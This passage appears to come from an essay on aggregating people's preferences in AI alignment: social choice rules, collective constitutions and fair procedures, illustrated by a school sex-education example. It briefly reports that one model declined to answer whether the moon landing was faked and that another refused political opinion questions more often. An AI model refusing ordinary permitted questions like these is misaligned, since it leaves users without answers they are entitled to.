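Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should draw on social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual judgements, and be open about which rule they choose for combining them. They expect this to produce fairer systems, fewer factual blind spots and wider acceptance. In one of their designs, a jury ranks the same set of answers, a named voting rule combines the rankings, and the reward model then learns from the result. The theory can't determine which rule a developer should choose, but critics could see the rule and object to it.

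Much of the work since then has looked for alternatives to the Borda count. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes choosing answers at random, with probabilities set so that no other answer or mixture would beat the lottery on average. If one option wins all its head-to-head votes, the lottery always picks it, so the school would get compulsory lessons. In the circle of 23 voters, the lottery would choose B about 64% of the time, A 27% and C 9%. Nash learning, which trains a model by having it compete against versions of itself, aims to produce the same lottery. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that Nash learning's worst-case loss of average satisfaction is the smallest possible for methods that get one comparison from each judge. But this guarantee only covers the average, and 45 parents would still find the school's policy unacceptable.

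Another approach still counts how strongly people feel but limits how much anyone can lose. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise total satisfaction while capping the harm to any person or group, though the developer still has to choose the cap. If no group of parents may end up below zero, the best option for the school is opt-out lessons, and total satisfaction is only 10 points lower than without the cap.

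Ordinary preference data don't record how strongly people feel, which such a rule needs. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per judge isn't enough to distinguish a group that barely cares from one evenly split between strong opposing views. Two comparisons per judge can be enough under fairly mild conditions, and the time a judge takes to answer may also help.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to recover some of the missing information by training reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of just one. Their dataset combined the choices of judges looking for helpful answers with those of judges looking for harmless ones. An ordinary reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on 25% of prompts designed to trick chatbots. A model that judged each answer by the bottom of its predicted range did so on 13%, and was nearly as good at recognising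 helpful answers. Using the bottom of the range resembles the rule of choosing what the fewest people find unacceptable. An agent could also treat a wide range as a signal to stop and ask, though the experiment didn't test that.

### Letting the public write the rules

A developer could ask the public to write the principles instead of choosing them itself. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, tried this. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, who proposed rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on them. Moderators removed duplicates and unusable proposals, leaving 275 statements.

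The researchers wanted to avoid simple majority rule. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted, and each statement's score was

share of group 1 who agree × share of group 2 who agree

A statement with 95% support in one group and 40% in the other would score 0.38. One with 85% in both would score 0.7225 and narrowly miss the cut-off of 0.723. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule, but the objection is only partly fair, since a large majority in one group isn't enough to get a statement past the cut-off.

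Participants agreed more than they disagreed. On the median statement, the gap between the shares voting "agree" and "disagree" was 75 percentage points. This may be evidence of common ground across party lines, as Huang and colleagues argue, but they also acknowledge that people who agree on a general principle may disagree about how to apply it. All 100 parents might support a rule that AI should be unbiased and still argue about the attendance list. The scoring method also left out statements that divided the two groups, so the resulting constitution gave the least guidance on contested norms.

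Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's own, keeping everything else the same. The two documents shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. As mentioned earlier, the model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why it wasn't, while the other model declined to answer. On political opinion questions, however, the public's model seems to have refused more often, and its answers were slightly further from those of every political group. Refusing may be suitable in a conversation, but a model can't complete an attendance list if it refuses to choose an answer.

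The organisers also made choices that could have affected the result. They wrote 21 statements to start the voting, excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, and set the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's. The school's agent has to weigh conflicting principles, but the organisers didn't ask participants how to do that.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that when the company consulted people in 19 countries, their rankings agreed with those of the model applying the Model Spec about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The first two categories include many contested norms. OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared, and its own staff decided which proposals to adopt. It acknowledges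 that on some questions "no single default will satisfy everyone" and suggests that it might eventually offer several defaults. In an earlier exercise, CIP's *AI Risk Prioritization*, OpenAI also kept the decisions, promising 1,000 Americans only that it would consider and respond to their views on AI risks.

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to record disagreement in a model's constitution. A committee of citizens and developers would mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A provision would count as contested only if the disagreement about it persisted after informed discussion, belonged to a recognisable group rather than scattered individuals, and concerned values rather than facts. The constitution would then include a main version and a minority version of that provision, with equal standing. A model could present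 both, defer to a human, or use the main version by default and the minority version in settings that suit it. For example, the school's agent might use opt-out lessons unless it was working for a religious school that had chosen opt-in.

A simulation of this process used 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers. The process reliably kept harmful provisions out until more than 55% of citizens were trying to insert them. But the simulation labels every provision as harmful or not, and contested norms have no such label that both sides accept. It also assumes that all the developers are well-intentioned. The security came largely from limiting the citizens' power. With developers in 75% of the committee seats, the process withstood any number of hostile citizens, but with developers in only 25%, it collapsed under heavy attack.

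### Can a fair procedure justify the result?

People often accept decisions they dislike because they think the procedure was fair, as most voters do when their candidate loses an election. The philosopher Iason Gabriel applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), arguing that developers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair rather than try to identify the true moral theory. The process for choosing these principles should give no side an arbitrary advantage, include everyone willing to cooperate, and produce detailed and stable guidance. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that a fair process matters because building a norm into an AI system may give some people illegitimate authority over others if nobody can justify that norm to everyone on its merits.

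This defence is partly convincing in the school example. If the parents vote every year under a rule they know in advance, the 15 who want opt-in lessons can lose without anyone treating them as inferior, and they can try again the next year. An agent that follows the result can also give them a reason for the policy, which it couldn't do if it had picked one from its training.

But people disagree about procedures too. Suppose the parents know what each rule would produce and rate the rules accordingly. If they chose a rule by majority vote, they would get majority rule. If they chose the rule that the fewest parents find unacceptable, they would get the rule of minimizing objections. If they added up their ratings, they would get the rule that goes by strength of feeling. Each rule would select itself, so none of them can settle the argument. Beltoft and colleagues describe a related difficulty,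 known in constitutional theory as the bootstrapping problem, which is that whoever designs the first procedure can't have got their authority from it.

Some procedures are still less arbitrary than others. The parents would normally choose a rule for many future decisions, without knowing which ones they would lose. Those who don't feel strongly about sex education may feel strongly about another issue and want protection when they are outnumbered on it. Parents who disagree about the best rule could still agree to reject a secret decision by the software company. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly argues that people can agree on norms far more easily than on a way to compare everyone's preferences.

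The defence is weaker when the same people keep losing. Strict religious families may be in the minority on sex education, dress, names and the spare room, and the chance to vote again helps them little if they expect to lose every time. Recording minority positions, as Beltoft and colleagues suggest, would at least reveal such a pattern. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) adds that people with more power, expertise and information will have more influence over any real procedure. A fair procedure can also reach a terrible result. In 1958 an honest vote of all American adults would probably have endorsed the bans on interracial marriage, so Gabriel also wanted the process to handle widespread moral error.

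It also matters whether the people bound by a decision belong to the group that made it. The parents chose this school, and they can question its governors or leave. They never agreed to follow the votes of 1,002 strangers in an AI company's experiment, however carefully the company selected them. The school's own procedure therefore gives an agent a better reason to adopt a policy than a developer's national consultation does, if the school has such a procedure and the agent asks before acting.
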